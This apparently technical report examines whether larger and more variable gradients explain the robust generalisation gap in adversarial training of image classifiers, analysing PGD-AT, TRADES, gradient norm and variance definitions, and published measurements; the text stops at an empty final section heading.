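# Gradient norm and gradient variance as explanations of the generalisation gap in adversarial training

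## Adversarial training and its generalisation gap

Adversarial training makes neural networks, usually image classifiers, resistant to small, deliberate changes in their inputs. It trains a network on copies of labelled images, each altered within a fixed limit to increase the network's loss as much as possible, whereas ordinary training uses the original images. The resulting networks withstand attacks that defeat ordinary ones, but they do so far better on the training images than on new images. This difference, called the robust generalisation gap, is much larger than the gap left by ordinary training.

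One of several competing explanations of the gap concerns gradients, the vectors a training algorithm uses to compute each adjustment to the network's parameters. According to this explanation, altered images produce larger and more variable gradients than unaltered ones, the usual training algorithm handles such gradients badly, and the network therefore generalises worse.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

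An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, even though a person would notice no relevant difference. The limit on the alteration is called the perturbation budget, ε. For small images, it usually allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its full range. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance at that budget. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the convolutional network VGG-19 in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The network misclassified 10.45 per cent of the unaltered test images and 100 per cent of the altered ones.

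Adversarial training addresses the weakness by solving a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\delta_i$ the change to the image. $L$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The condition under the maximum limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. The inner problem (the maximum) is to find the change to each image that increases the loss most, and the outer problem (the minimum) is to find parameters that keep the loss low under those changes.

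Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from a random change within the budget and then repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

This formula takes the gradient with respect to the image and holds the parameters fixed. The sign of the gradient at each pixel gives the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction and then clips any change that exceeds the budget. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) follows a common recipe of ten steps with $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

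PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Robust accuracy, the share of perturbed images that a network classifies correctly, is therefore always measured against a particular attack. When Rice and colleagues attacked the same network with two implementations of PGD, its error was 42.3 per cent with one and 43.2 per cent with the other, so differences of about a point between papers may mean very little.

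### The outer step

Once PGD has perturbed a batch of images, the training algorithm treats them as ordinary data and updates the parameters. The usual algorithm is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, or momentum SGD:

$$v_{t+1}=\beta v_t+\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_\theta L_i,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,v_{t+1}$$

$B_t$ is the mini-batch, a small random sample of training examples, and $\nabla_\theta L_i$ is the per-example gradient, the gradient of the loss on one perturbed image, this time with respect to the parameters. The algorithm averages these gradients, adds the average to a decaying sum of earlier averages, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this sum, with a step size that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. With the usual $\beta$ = 0.9, a mini-batch from ten updates ago still has about a third of its original weight.

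For CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues used mini-batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1, which they divided by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. (An epoch is one pass through the training set, here about 390 updates.) They also applied weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero, at a strength of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Large steps keep the parameters moving, so cutting the learning rate lets them settle into a closer fit to the training data.

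All of this comes from ordinary training, but in adversarial training each update also changes the images that later updates will use, because PGD computes each perturbation against the current parameters. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026), a theoretical analysis of simple models, links this dependence to the known sensitivity of adversarial training to the learning-rate schedule, weight decay and the length of training. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan and Huang, 2026) reports that SGD is still the default for adversarial training. It adds that adaptive optimizers, which rescale the step for each parameter, often help ordinary training but may give less robust networks.

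### PGD-AT and TRADES

Training on the min-max objective above, with PGD for the inner problem, goes by the name PGD-AT. The network never sees an unperturbed image. The main alternative, TRADES, dates from 2019 and keeps the unperturbed image in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

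The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises changes in the network's predictions when an image is perturbed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses the originally recommended value of 6 for CIFAR-10.

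The inner problem also differs. In PGD-AT, the attack pushes the network's prediction away from the correct label. In TRADES, it pushes the prediction away from the one the network makes on the clean image, without using the label. The per-example gradients of the two methods therefore come from different loss functions, so comparing their sizes requires some care.

### Two quantities under one name

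The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, both measured at the same point in training. Robust overfitting is the fall in robust test accuracy from the best checkpoint (the saved copy of the network that did best on the test set) to the last one.

The generalisation gap and robust overfitting can differ widely in size. Suppose a network ends training with robust accuracy of 88 per cent on the training set and 46 per cent on the test set, and that its robust test accuracy had peaked earlier at 52 per cent. The gap at the end is 88 − 46 = 42 points, while robust overfitting is 52 − 46 = 6 points. Keeping the earlier checkpoint avoids all 6 points of overfitting, but a gap remains if robust training accuracy at that epoch was above 52 per cent.

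The gap can also close when a network becomes less robust. Rice and colleagues found that strong penalties on parameter size made the training and test curves coincide, but also made the networks less robust on both sets. In the extreme case, Xiao's ordinary VGG-19 failed on every perturbed image in both sets, so its robust gap was zero.

The literature often conflates the generalisation gap with robust overfitting. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, define the gap as above but take a smaller gap as a sign of less robust overfitting. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, measure "overfitting" as the drop from the best accuracy to the last, divided by the best. Their PGD-AT network fell from 50.87 to 44.15 per cent, which they record as 13.2 per cent. This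 measure does not use training accuracy. *Does Order Matter* (2026) separates the two more clearly. It defines poor robust generalisation as low training error with high test error, and robust overfitting as further training lowering the training loss while test performance gets worse.

Catastrophic overfitting, despite its name, is a different failure from robust overfitting. It occurs in training with computationally light single-step attacks, when robustness suddenly collapses because the network has adapted only to the weak attack. A stronger attack exposes the collapse even on the training images, whereas robust overfitting, as Rice and colleagues point out, does not show on the training set.

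### The rise in test error after the learning rate falls

Practitioners of ordinary deep learning had become used to training for as long as possible, since test performance seldom suffered. In 2020 Rice and colleagues showed that prolonged adversarial training can harm robust test performance. They trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT. Robust test error dropped briefly to 43.2 per cent after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4 per cent over the rest of training, while training error kept falling. Error on clean test images improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9 to 13.4 per cent, so the decline was specific to robustness.

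The same pattern appeared in other datasets and with other training methods:

| Dataset | Training method | ε | Lowest robust test error (%) | Robust test error at the end (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 8/255 | 45.0 | 50.6 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-step attack | 8/255 | 53.7 | 59.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
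| SVHN (house numbers) | PGD-AT | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | PGD-AT | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and the network's error fluctuated by almost nine points in the last epochs.

The rise in error is closely, but not strictly, tied to cuts in the learning rate. On SVHN the error began to rise before any cut, probably because training started at a learning rate of 0.01, which was already low enough for overfitting. Smoother schedules gave smoother error curves, but the error still rose eventually and the best checkpoint was worse. A small network trained with the short default schedule of TRADES did not overfit. Single-step training with a cyclic learning rate, which climbs and then falls back to zero, could also finish at its best point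 if the number of epochs was just right, but with more epochs the overfitting returned.

Larger networks overfitted too. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet lowered its best robust test error to 41.8 per cent and its final error to 48.8 per cent, which still left a gap of 7 points. Used alone, none of the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on the parameters and stronger data augmentation, did better than early stopping. Choosing a smaller network's checkpoint with 1,000 held-out training images gave a robust test error of 46.9 per cent, compared with 46.7 per cent for its best checkpoint. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled data did clearly better than early stopping alone, with an error of 40.2 per cent.

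*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but vulnerable at the last. The network still classified most of them correctly when clean, but its accuracy on them fell steeply as the perturbation grew. This fits the 2020 CIFAR-10 result, in which clean error fell while robust error rose.

### How large the gap is

Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs. The network misclassified 0.02 per cent of the perturbed training images and 58.92 per cent of the perturbed test images, a robust generalisation gap of 58.90 percentage points. Its gap on clean images was 26.34 points, compared with 10.45 points for a VGG-19 trained without adversarial examples, so adversarial training worsened generalisation even on clean images.

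Newer methods have narrowed the gap without closing it. In 2026, Luo and colleagues compared eight of them on a Wide ResNet and measured robust gaps of 2.86 to 10.36 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255, the gaps were 8.72 to 19.72 points. The training schedule, as well as the methods, probably helps explain why these gaps are smaller than Xiao's 58.90 points. Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs had only 20 epochs after the first learning rate cut, compared with 100 in Xiao's.

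Robust overfitting also persists. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8 per cent in epoch 108, then fell to 42.5 per cent by the end of training.

### The explanation under test

Most early research on adversarial training concentrated on the inner problem: stronger attacks, cheaper attacks, other losses. Dabouei and colleagues turned to the outer one in 2022 and asked whether momentum SGD, an algorithm that researchers had developed for ordinary training, suits adversarial training at all. Their answer was that it does not, and the explanation that grew out of their work rests on three premises:

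1. Adversarial training makes gradients larger and more variable. (Larger refers to the average length of the per-example gradients, more variable to their spread around their mean.)
2. Such gradients harm optimizers of the SGD family.
3. This harm widens the robust generalisation gap.

Each premise can fail while the other two hold, so each is tested separately below, in order. The third is the least obvious, because an optimizer in difficulty should fit the training set badly, which would make the gap smaller. Yet SGD brought Xiao's network to almost zero robust error on the training images, so if the gradients do harm, they must do it by affecting which solution the optimizer reaches. The direct evidence that Dabouei and colleagues offer for the third premise also concerns robust overfitting, the fall from best to last checkpoint, and does not automatically carry over to the gap.

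## What gradient norm and gradient variance measure

The premise that adversarial training makes gradients "larger and more variable" combines two claims, one about gradient norm and one about gradient variance. Gradients can have large norms and be almost identical, and two sets of gradients with the same average norm can have very different variances.

### Norm, mean and variance

Let $g_i=\nabla_\theta L_i$ be the per-example gradient for training image $i$, a vector with one entry for each parameter of the network. In adversarial training, $L_i$ is the loss on the perturbed image. For $n$ examples at fixed parameters, define

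$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|,\qquad \bar g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i-\bar g\|^2.$$

The gradient norm $\mu$ is the average length of the gradients. The norm of the mean, $\|\bar g\|$, is the length of the average gradient, which an optimizer would follow if it used the whole training set at every step. Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel in $\bar g$ but not in $\mu$, so $\|\bar g\|$ never exceeds $\mu$. The gradient variance $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances of the gradient's entries, which equals the trace of the covariance matrix.

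Dabouei and colleagues instead define $\sigma^2$ as the maximum of this variance over all possible parameters, because convergence proofs require a bound that holds everywhere. That maximum cannot change during training, so the curves they plot epoch by epoch must show the variance at the current parameters, as defined here.

A short calculation connects the three quantities. Expanding the square gives

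$$\|g_i-\bar g\|^2=\|g_i\|^2-2\langle g_i,\bar g\rangle+\|\bar g\|^2,$$

and averaging over the examples turns the middle term into $-2\|\bar g\|^2$, so that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|^2=\|\bar g\|^2+\sigma^2.$$

The mean squared norm equals the squared norm of the mean plus the variance. Three pairs of gradients in two dimensions, each with lengths 3 and 1, show how much the direction matters:

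| Gradients | Average norm μ | Mean squared norm | Mean gradient | Squared norm of the mean | Variance σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (3, 0) and (−1, 0) | 2 | 5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |

Evidence about the norm is therefore not evidence about the variance, although the two tend to move together. Doubling every gradient doubles the norm and quadruples the variance. Near a minimum of the training loss, $\bar g$ is close to zero, so the variance almost equals the mean squared norm. If both rise late in training, they may reflect much the same change.

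A few very large gradients can also raise the variance while hardly affecting the average norm. If 99 gradients have norm 1 and one has norm 101, the average norm is 2, but the mean squared norm is 103. If all 100 gradients had norm 2, the mean squared norm would be 4.

### The effect of the batch size

Let $G_B$ be the average gradient over a mini-batch of $B$ examples, which is all that momentum SGD uses. If the examples are independent random draws, their deviations from $\bar g$ are uncorrelated and partly cancel, which gives

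$$\mathbb{E}\|G_B-\bar g\|^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{B},\qquad \mathbb{E}\|G_B\|^2=\|\bar g\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

In practice, each epoch uses every training image once. The factor $1/B$ then becomes roughly $1/B-1/D$, where $D$ is the size of the training set (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*). For a batch of 128 from 50,000 images, the correction is about a quarter of one per cent. Consistent with the rule, Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020) found in *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* that doubling the batch size halved the variance throughout training on image classifiers.

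The batch size thus affects any reported "gradient norm". If $\|\bar g\|=1$ and $\sigma^2=128$, a typical per-example gradient has length about 11.4 ($\sqrt{129}$), and the gradient of a 128-image batch has length about 1.4. A log of mini-batch gradient norms gives neither $\mu$ nor $\|\bar g\|$.

Such logs are common because per-example gradients are awkward to obtain. Most software averages over the batch before it returns a gradient. Goodfellow (2015) addressed this limitation in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* with a faster way to compute the individual norms. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid per-example gradients in *OpenGNS*, a collection of more than 400 training runs, by measuring the squared norm at two batch sizes and solving for the two unknowns. In the example above, the expected squared norm is 5 for a batch of 32 and 2 for a batch of 128. The difference of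 3 equals $\sigma^2(1/32-1/128)$, so $\sigma^2=128$.

Most image classifiers use batch normalisation, which during training standardises each layer's activations with the mean and variance of the current batch. The loss on one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, the network uses stored averages instead, which removes this dependence, but the gradients are then not exactly the ones the optimiser used.

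### Spread, change over time and jumps

Researchers use words such as "fluctuation" and "instability" for different properties of gradients. One is the spread across examples at fixed parameters, which $\sigma^2$ measures. Another is the change from one training step to the next, which appears as a jagged curve in a training log. This change combines the effects of the random choice of images, the movement of the parameters and, in adversarial training, the new perturbations that PGD finds at each step.

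The remaining property is the gradient jump, an abrupt change in the gradient when the parameters barely move. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, derived a bound that permits such jumps. Write $\bar g_\epsilon(\theta)$ for the average gradient at budget $\epsilon$ and parameters $\theta$. If the parameters move by a step $s$, then

$$\|\bar g_\epsilon(\theta+s)-\bar g_\epsilon(\theta)\|\le C_\theta\|s\|+2\epsilon\,C_x.$$

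The constants $C_\theta$ and $C_x$ bound how fast the gradient changes with the parameters and with the input, respectively. In ordinary training, $\epsilon=0$ and only the first term remains, so a tiny step changes the gradient only slightly. In adversarial training, the second term is also present, and it does not shrink with the step.

Liu and colleagues illustrate an effect they call "gradient scattering" with one parameter $\theta$, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$. The worst input within the budget is $1+\epsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $1-\epsilon$ when $\theta$ is negative. The gradient is therefore $(1-\epsilon)/2$ just to the left of $\theta=0$ and $(1+\epsilon)/2$ just to the right, a jump of $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.6$, it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With only one example, the variance is zero at every value of $\theta$, so a gradient can jump without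 any spread across examples, although the term "gradient scattering" is easy to mistake for variance.

The bound allows jumps in the gradient but does not prove that they occur. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) objects that the bound leaves out how the worst-case input depends on the parameters. If that input changes at most in proportion to the change in the parameters, so does the gradient, and it does not jump. This condition fails in the one-parameter example because the worst-case input switches from one end of its range to the other at $\theta=0$. How often something similar happens in a deep network has to be measured.

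### Parameter gradients and input gradients

PGD uses the input gradient, which has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image, one per colour value. The optimizer uses the parameter gradient, which has about 11 million entries for a ResNet-18. The explanation under test concerns only parameter gradients.

The parameter gradient and the input gradient are related. In a linear model with output $w\cdot x$, the parameter gradient is $\ell' x$ and the input gradient is $\ell' w$, where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Both are long when $\ell'$ is large, so examples with long input gradients also tend to have long parameter gradients. Dabouei and colleagues found a linear correlation between the two norms across 1,000 training images, in both ordinary and adversarial training, and it strengthened as training went on. They use it to estimate parameter-gradient norms with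 less computation. The correlation holds between examples within one network, so it does not imply that a network with shorter input gradients has shorter parameter gradients. In the linear model, shrinking $w$ shortens the input gradient directly but affects the parameter gradient only through $\ell'$.

In research on which images are hard to classify, "variance of gradients" means something different. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) and *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) describe it as a score for a single image, computed by taking the variance of the input gradient at each pixel across several stages of training, then averaging over the pixels. By contrast, $\sigma^2$ measures how the parameter gradients vary across many images at one moment in training.

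### Why badly fitted examples have long gradients

A classifier produces one score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For the correct class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k-1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. The gradient at the logits is thus the predicted probabilities minus the label, where the label is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This difference is the error vector, and the chain rule extends it to the parameters:

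$$g_i=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_\theta z_k.$$

With two classes, the error vector has length $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$, which is about 0.01 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 99 per cent, 0.71 at 50 per cent and 1.27 at 10 per cent. The error vector for a badly misclassified image is therefore about 90 times as long as for a confidently correct one. With ten classes, the length is between 1.05 and 1.41 times $1-p_y$, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes.

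The length of the parameter gradient also depends on the logit gradients $\nabla_\theta z_k$. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) explain that the error vector alone approximates this length well when the logit gradients are roughly perpendicular to one another and similar in length across classes and examples. In their experiments with ordinary training, the approximation became accurate after a few epochs.

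Before training starts, an example's gradient norm is a poor measure of its error. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce the original results for gradient norms at initialisation, which a software bug had distorted, and found that these norms correlated with the size of the input. A likely reason is that an untrained network gives every class a similar probability. The error vectors then have nearly equal lengths, so most of the differences in gradient norm come from the logit gradients.

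The longest error vectors often belong to unusual or mislabelled images. If a network correctly recognises what a mislabelled image shows, it gives the assigned label a low probability, which makes the gradient large. Paul and colleagues found that leaving out a small share of the highest-scoring examples improved test accuracy, and improved it more when they had corrupted some of the labels.

Similar reasoning applies to adversarial training. PGD searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, and cross-entropy rises only when $p_y$ falls. At fixed parameters, a successful attack therefore tends to lengthen the error vector, and with two classes it always does. Larger gradients may thus be a result of hard examples rather than a separate cause of poor generalisation. Testing whether adversarial training affects the gradients in any other way would require comparing networks at the same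 training loss.

Studies that report error vectors in place of gradients cannot fully settle the question either, because they leave out any change in the logit gradients. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) and *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still use the length of the error vector as a proxy for gradient size. Lee, Lee and colleagues find that this length grows with the perturbation budget mainly for hard images.

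TRADES needs separate treatment because of its second term. The gradient of that term with respect to the perturbed image's logits is the perturbed prediction minus the clean one, multiplied by the weight 1/λ. If the network misclassifies an image in the same way with and without the perturbation, the image contributes almost nothing to this gradient, whereas in PGD-AT it would have a long error vector.

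### Why raw values do not compare across networks

Two networks can compute the same function and have gradients of different lengths. Take a network with two weights and output $a\,b\,x$. The gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(b,a)$ times a common factor. With $a=b=1$, its length is 1.4 times that factor. With $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, the output and the factor are unchanged, but the length is 10.0 times the factor. The norm is about seven times as large and the variance about fifty times as large. The same rescaling works between layers of deep networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero.

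Batch normalisation makes the scale of the weights still more arbitrary. If a layer feeds directly into a normalisation step, doubling all its weights $w$ leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient. The gradient is also perpendicular to $w$, so each gradient step makes the weights slightly longer, while weight decay makes them shorter. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, calculates where the two effects balance. For momentum SGD with learning rate $\eta$, momentum $\beta$ and weight decay $\kappa$, the ratio for the mini-batch gradient settles at

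$$\frac{\|G_B\|}{\|w\|}=\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa(1-\beta)}{\eta}}.$$

With the usual CIFAR-10 settings ($\eta=0.1$, $\beta=0.9$, $\kappa=5\times10^{-4}$), the ratio is 0.032. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, it moves towards 0.1. If nothing else changes, the weight norm shrinks by a factor of about 1.8 and the gradient norm grows by the same factor, which more than triples the variance.

A rise in gradient norm after a learning-rate cut may therefore have nothing to do with adversarial examples. Defazio confirmed the predicted ratio for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although the weights did not adjust fast enough to maintain it when the learning rate fell quickly at the end of training. Adjusting the weight decay removed the sharp late rise in gradient norm but left a slower one. On small datasets such as CIFAR-10, the error vectors shrink as the network fits its training set, which counteracts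 the effect. Weight decay can also affect the gradient norm without a learning-rate cut. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), a study of language-model training, the gradient norm more than doubled during a run with a weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier at 0.002.

Gradient norm and variance also depend on model size. If the entries of the gradient stay about the same size, quadrupling the number of parameters doubles the norm and quadruples the variance. Dabouei and colleagues therefore scale the maximum gradient length in their optimizer with the square root of the number of parameters.

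Some papers average the variance over the parameters instead of summing it, to remove the effect of network size. Faghri and colleagues do this with the variance of the mini-batch gradient. For a network with 11 million parameters and batches of 128, their measure would be 10⁻⁴ when $\sigma^2$ is about 140,000. Published variances can therefore differ by many orders of magnitude just because they are defined differently.

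### What normalised variance corrects

Even with one definition throughout, Faghri and colleagues found raw variance misleading. It reached about 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10 and stayed below 10⁻⁶ on ImageNet, although training on ImageNet usually takes ten times as many iterations. They proposed normalised variance, which measures the noise relative to the gradient itself:

$$\zeta=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|G_B-\bar g\|^2}{\|\bar g\|^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{B\,\|\bar g\|^2}.$$

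The 2020 paper gives the denominator as the mean squared gradient. By the identity above, that ratio could never exceed 1, but the paper reports values above 1 for ImageNet. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Faghri, 2022) divides by the squared norm of the full gradient in its convergence analysis, as this report does, and that ratio has no upper limit. At $\zeta=1$, the noise is as strong as the signal. McCandlish and colleagues omit the factor $B$ and call the resulting ratio, $\sigma^2/\|\bar g\|^2$, the gradient noise scale. The gradient noise scale is 0.25, 1 and 4 for the three pairs of gradients in the table.

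If every gradient becomes ten times longer, the numerator and denominator both grow a hundredfold and the ratio stays the same. Normalising therefore removes the units of the loss, any common rescaling of the gradients and most of the effect of model size. It does not fully remove the effect of rescaling some layers relative to others, which changes how much each layer contributes to the two sums. On this measure the datasets were in a more plausible order, with values below 1 for CIFAR-10 and above 1 for ImageNet.

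Dividing the variance by the squared norm of the mean gradient also does not remove the effect of fit. If $\sigma^2$ falls from 100 to 50 during training while $\|\bar g\|^2$ falls from 10 to 1, the noise scale rises from 10 to 50. Faghri and colleagues found that raw and normalised variance both rose for most of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially after cuts in the learning rate. Their CIFAR-10 network had no batch normalisation, so Defazio's mechanism cannot explain the rise there. They add that the raw variance eventually drops to zero with a larger network, longer training and a falling learning rate.

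Comparisons of noise scale need to control for both training loss and learning rate. Aach and colleagues found that networks of different widths had roughly equal noise scales at the same training loss when initialisation and learning rates were adjusted to width. These networks included ResNet-18 variants with 11 to 179 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. In a language model, however, changing only the learning rate shifted the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. None of these runs used adversarial training.

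A single variance figure also does not show the directions in which the gradients differ. In *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019), training runs with about the same average gradient variance converged at clearly different speeds when the noise was distributed differently over the parameters.

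## How adversarial training changes the gradients

The first premise is that adversarial training makes gradients larger and more variable. The evidence for it comes mainly from measurements published in 2022 by Dabouei and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller convolutional network, VGG-8, on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They trained each network once on clean images and once on images perturbed with ten-step PGD, using a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. Over 100 epochs, they estimated the norm μ and the variance σ² of the per-example gradients, and they describe these estimates as rough.

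The gradient norm and variance were higher in adversarial training than in ordinary training on both datasets. The gap widened at epoch 75, when the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. In ordinary training, both then fell sharply, which Dabouei and colleagues took as a sign that the network was converging to a local minimum. In adversarial training, the norm grew and the variance rose steeply.

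### The rise after the learning-rate cut

The higher level before the cut is easy to explain, since PGD makes images harder to classify and badly fitted images have large gradients. The rise after the cut is more puzzling, because a lower learning rate normally improves the fit to the training set, which shortens the error vectors on average. In Rice's experiments, for instance, robust training error kept falling after the cut. If Dabouei and colleagues took their estimates from training images, as seems likely, the logit gradients must have grown by more than the error vectors shrank.

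One possible reason is weight decay, which can shrink the weights after a learning-rate cut. In layers that feed into batch normalisation, smaller weights lead to larger gradients. Dabouei and colleagues used a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ as their standard settings. With these settings and a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay alone multiplies the weights by about 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁵ per update, or by 0.61 over the roughly 9,750 updates in the 25 epochs after the cut. This could make the gradients of those layers up to 1.6 times as large, and their variance up to 2.7 times as large, without any contribution from the perturbations. These are upper limits because the gradient steps also increase the size of the weights.

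The comparison with ordinary training does not rule out weight decay as a cause of the late rise in gradient norm. Weight decay also acts in ordinary training, but the error vectors there shrink almost to zero, which hides its effect. Defazio also found a late rise in the ordinary training of a language model with 120 million parameters, and adjusting the weight decay removed most of it. The rise appeared in a run of 200 billion tokens, but a run of 10 billion was too short to show it. Repeating the 2022 experiment with the same adjustment would show how much of the rise is due to adversarial training.

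A lower learning rate can go with smaller gradients. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) studies training with single-step attacks, where catastrophic overfitting can occur. The paper reports the average per-example gradient norm on a fixed batch of 256 images, with the batch-normalisation statistics frozen so that each image had its own gradient. The norm grew rapidly as robustness collapsed. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 early in training kept the norm lower and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

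### Growth with the perturbation budget

Dabouei and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget and averaged the gradient norm and variance over all training epochs. They did not compute the ratio in the last column, which comes from dividing their two figures.

| ε (in 255ths) | Gradient norm μ | Gradient variance σ² | σ²/μ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 4.25 | 118.1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 118.7 | 4.6 |
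| 4 | 6.09 | 121.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 7.73 | 141.7 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 10.04 | 185.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 14.21 | 253.5 | 1.3 |

The norm and the variance both grow with each increase in the budget, so the premise holds in absolute terms, but they grow at different rates. Up to a budget of 4/255, the norm grows by 43 per cent and the variance by only 3 per cent. Most of the growth in variance comes at larger budgets. The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255, so the CIFAR-10 figures give little reason to expect much extra variance there.

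The spread of the gradients shrinks relative to their norm. The norm in adversarial training at 8/255 is 2.4 times its value in ordinary training. If every gradient had simply become 2.4 times as long, the variance would have grown 5.6-fold, to about 660, but the measured variance is 185.2.

The ratio also indicates how unequal the gradients' lengths are. The mean squared length is at least σ², so in ordinary training the root-mean-square length is at least 10.9, more than 2.5 times the average length of 4.25. The lengths must therefore differ greatly, with many short gradients and a few long ones. At 10/255, the lower bound on the root-mean-square length is 15.9, close to the average length of 14.2, so the lengths could be much more equal.

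As a simplification, suppose that the mean gradient is negligible and that each gradient is either zero or of one fixed length. The figures then imply that 15 per cent of gradients have length 28 in ordinary training, while 80 per cent have length 18 in adversarial training at 10/255. Here, adversarial training makes long gradients common without making the longest ones longer. The real distribution is certainly less simple. Because the figures are averages over epochs, the long gradients in ordinary training may also come from the early epochs, when the network does not yet fit most images, rather than from a few unusual images.

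These figures do not show how noisy the gradients are relative to the signal that SGD follows, the mean gradient $\bar g$. The length of $\bar g$ never exceeds μ but can be much smaller. The gradient noise scale, $\sigma^2/\|\bar g\|^2$, is therefore at least 6.5 in ordinary training and at least 1.3 at 10/255, but no upper limit can be derived from the table. If $\|\bar g\|$ were 1 in both cases, the noise scale would rise from 118 to 254. If $\|\bar g\|$ grew in proportion to μ, the noise scale would fall to about a fifth of its value in ordinary training. Dabouei and colleagues do not report $\|\bar g\|$, so the claim that adversarial gradients are "more variable" is established only for the absolute variance.

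### Hard images and random noise

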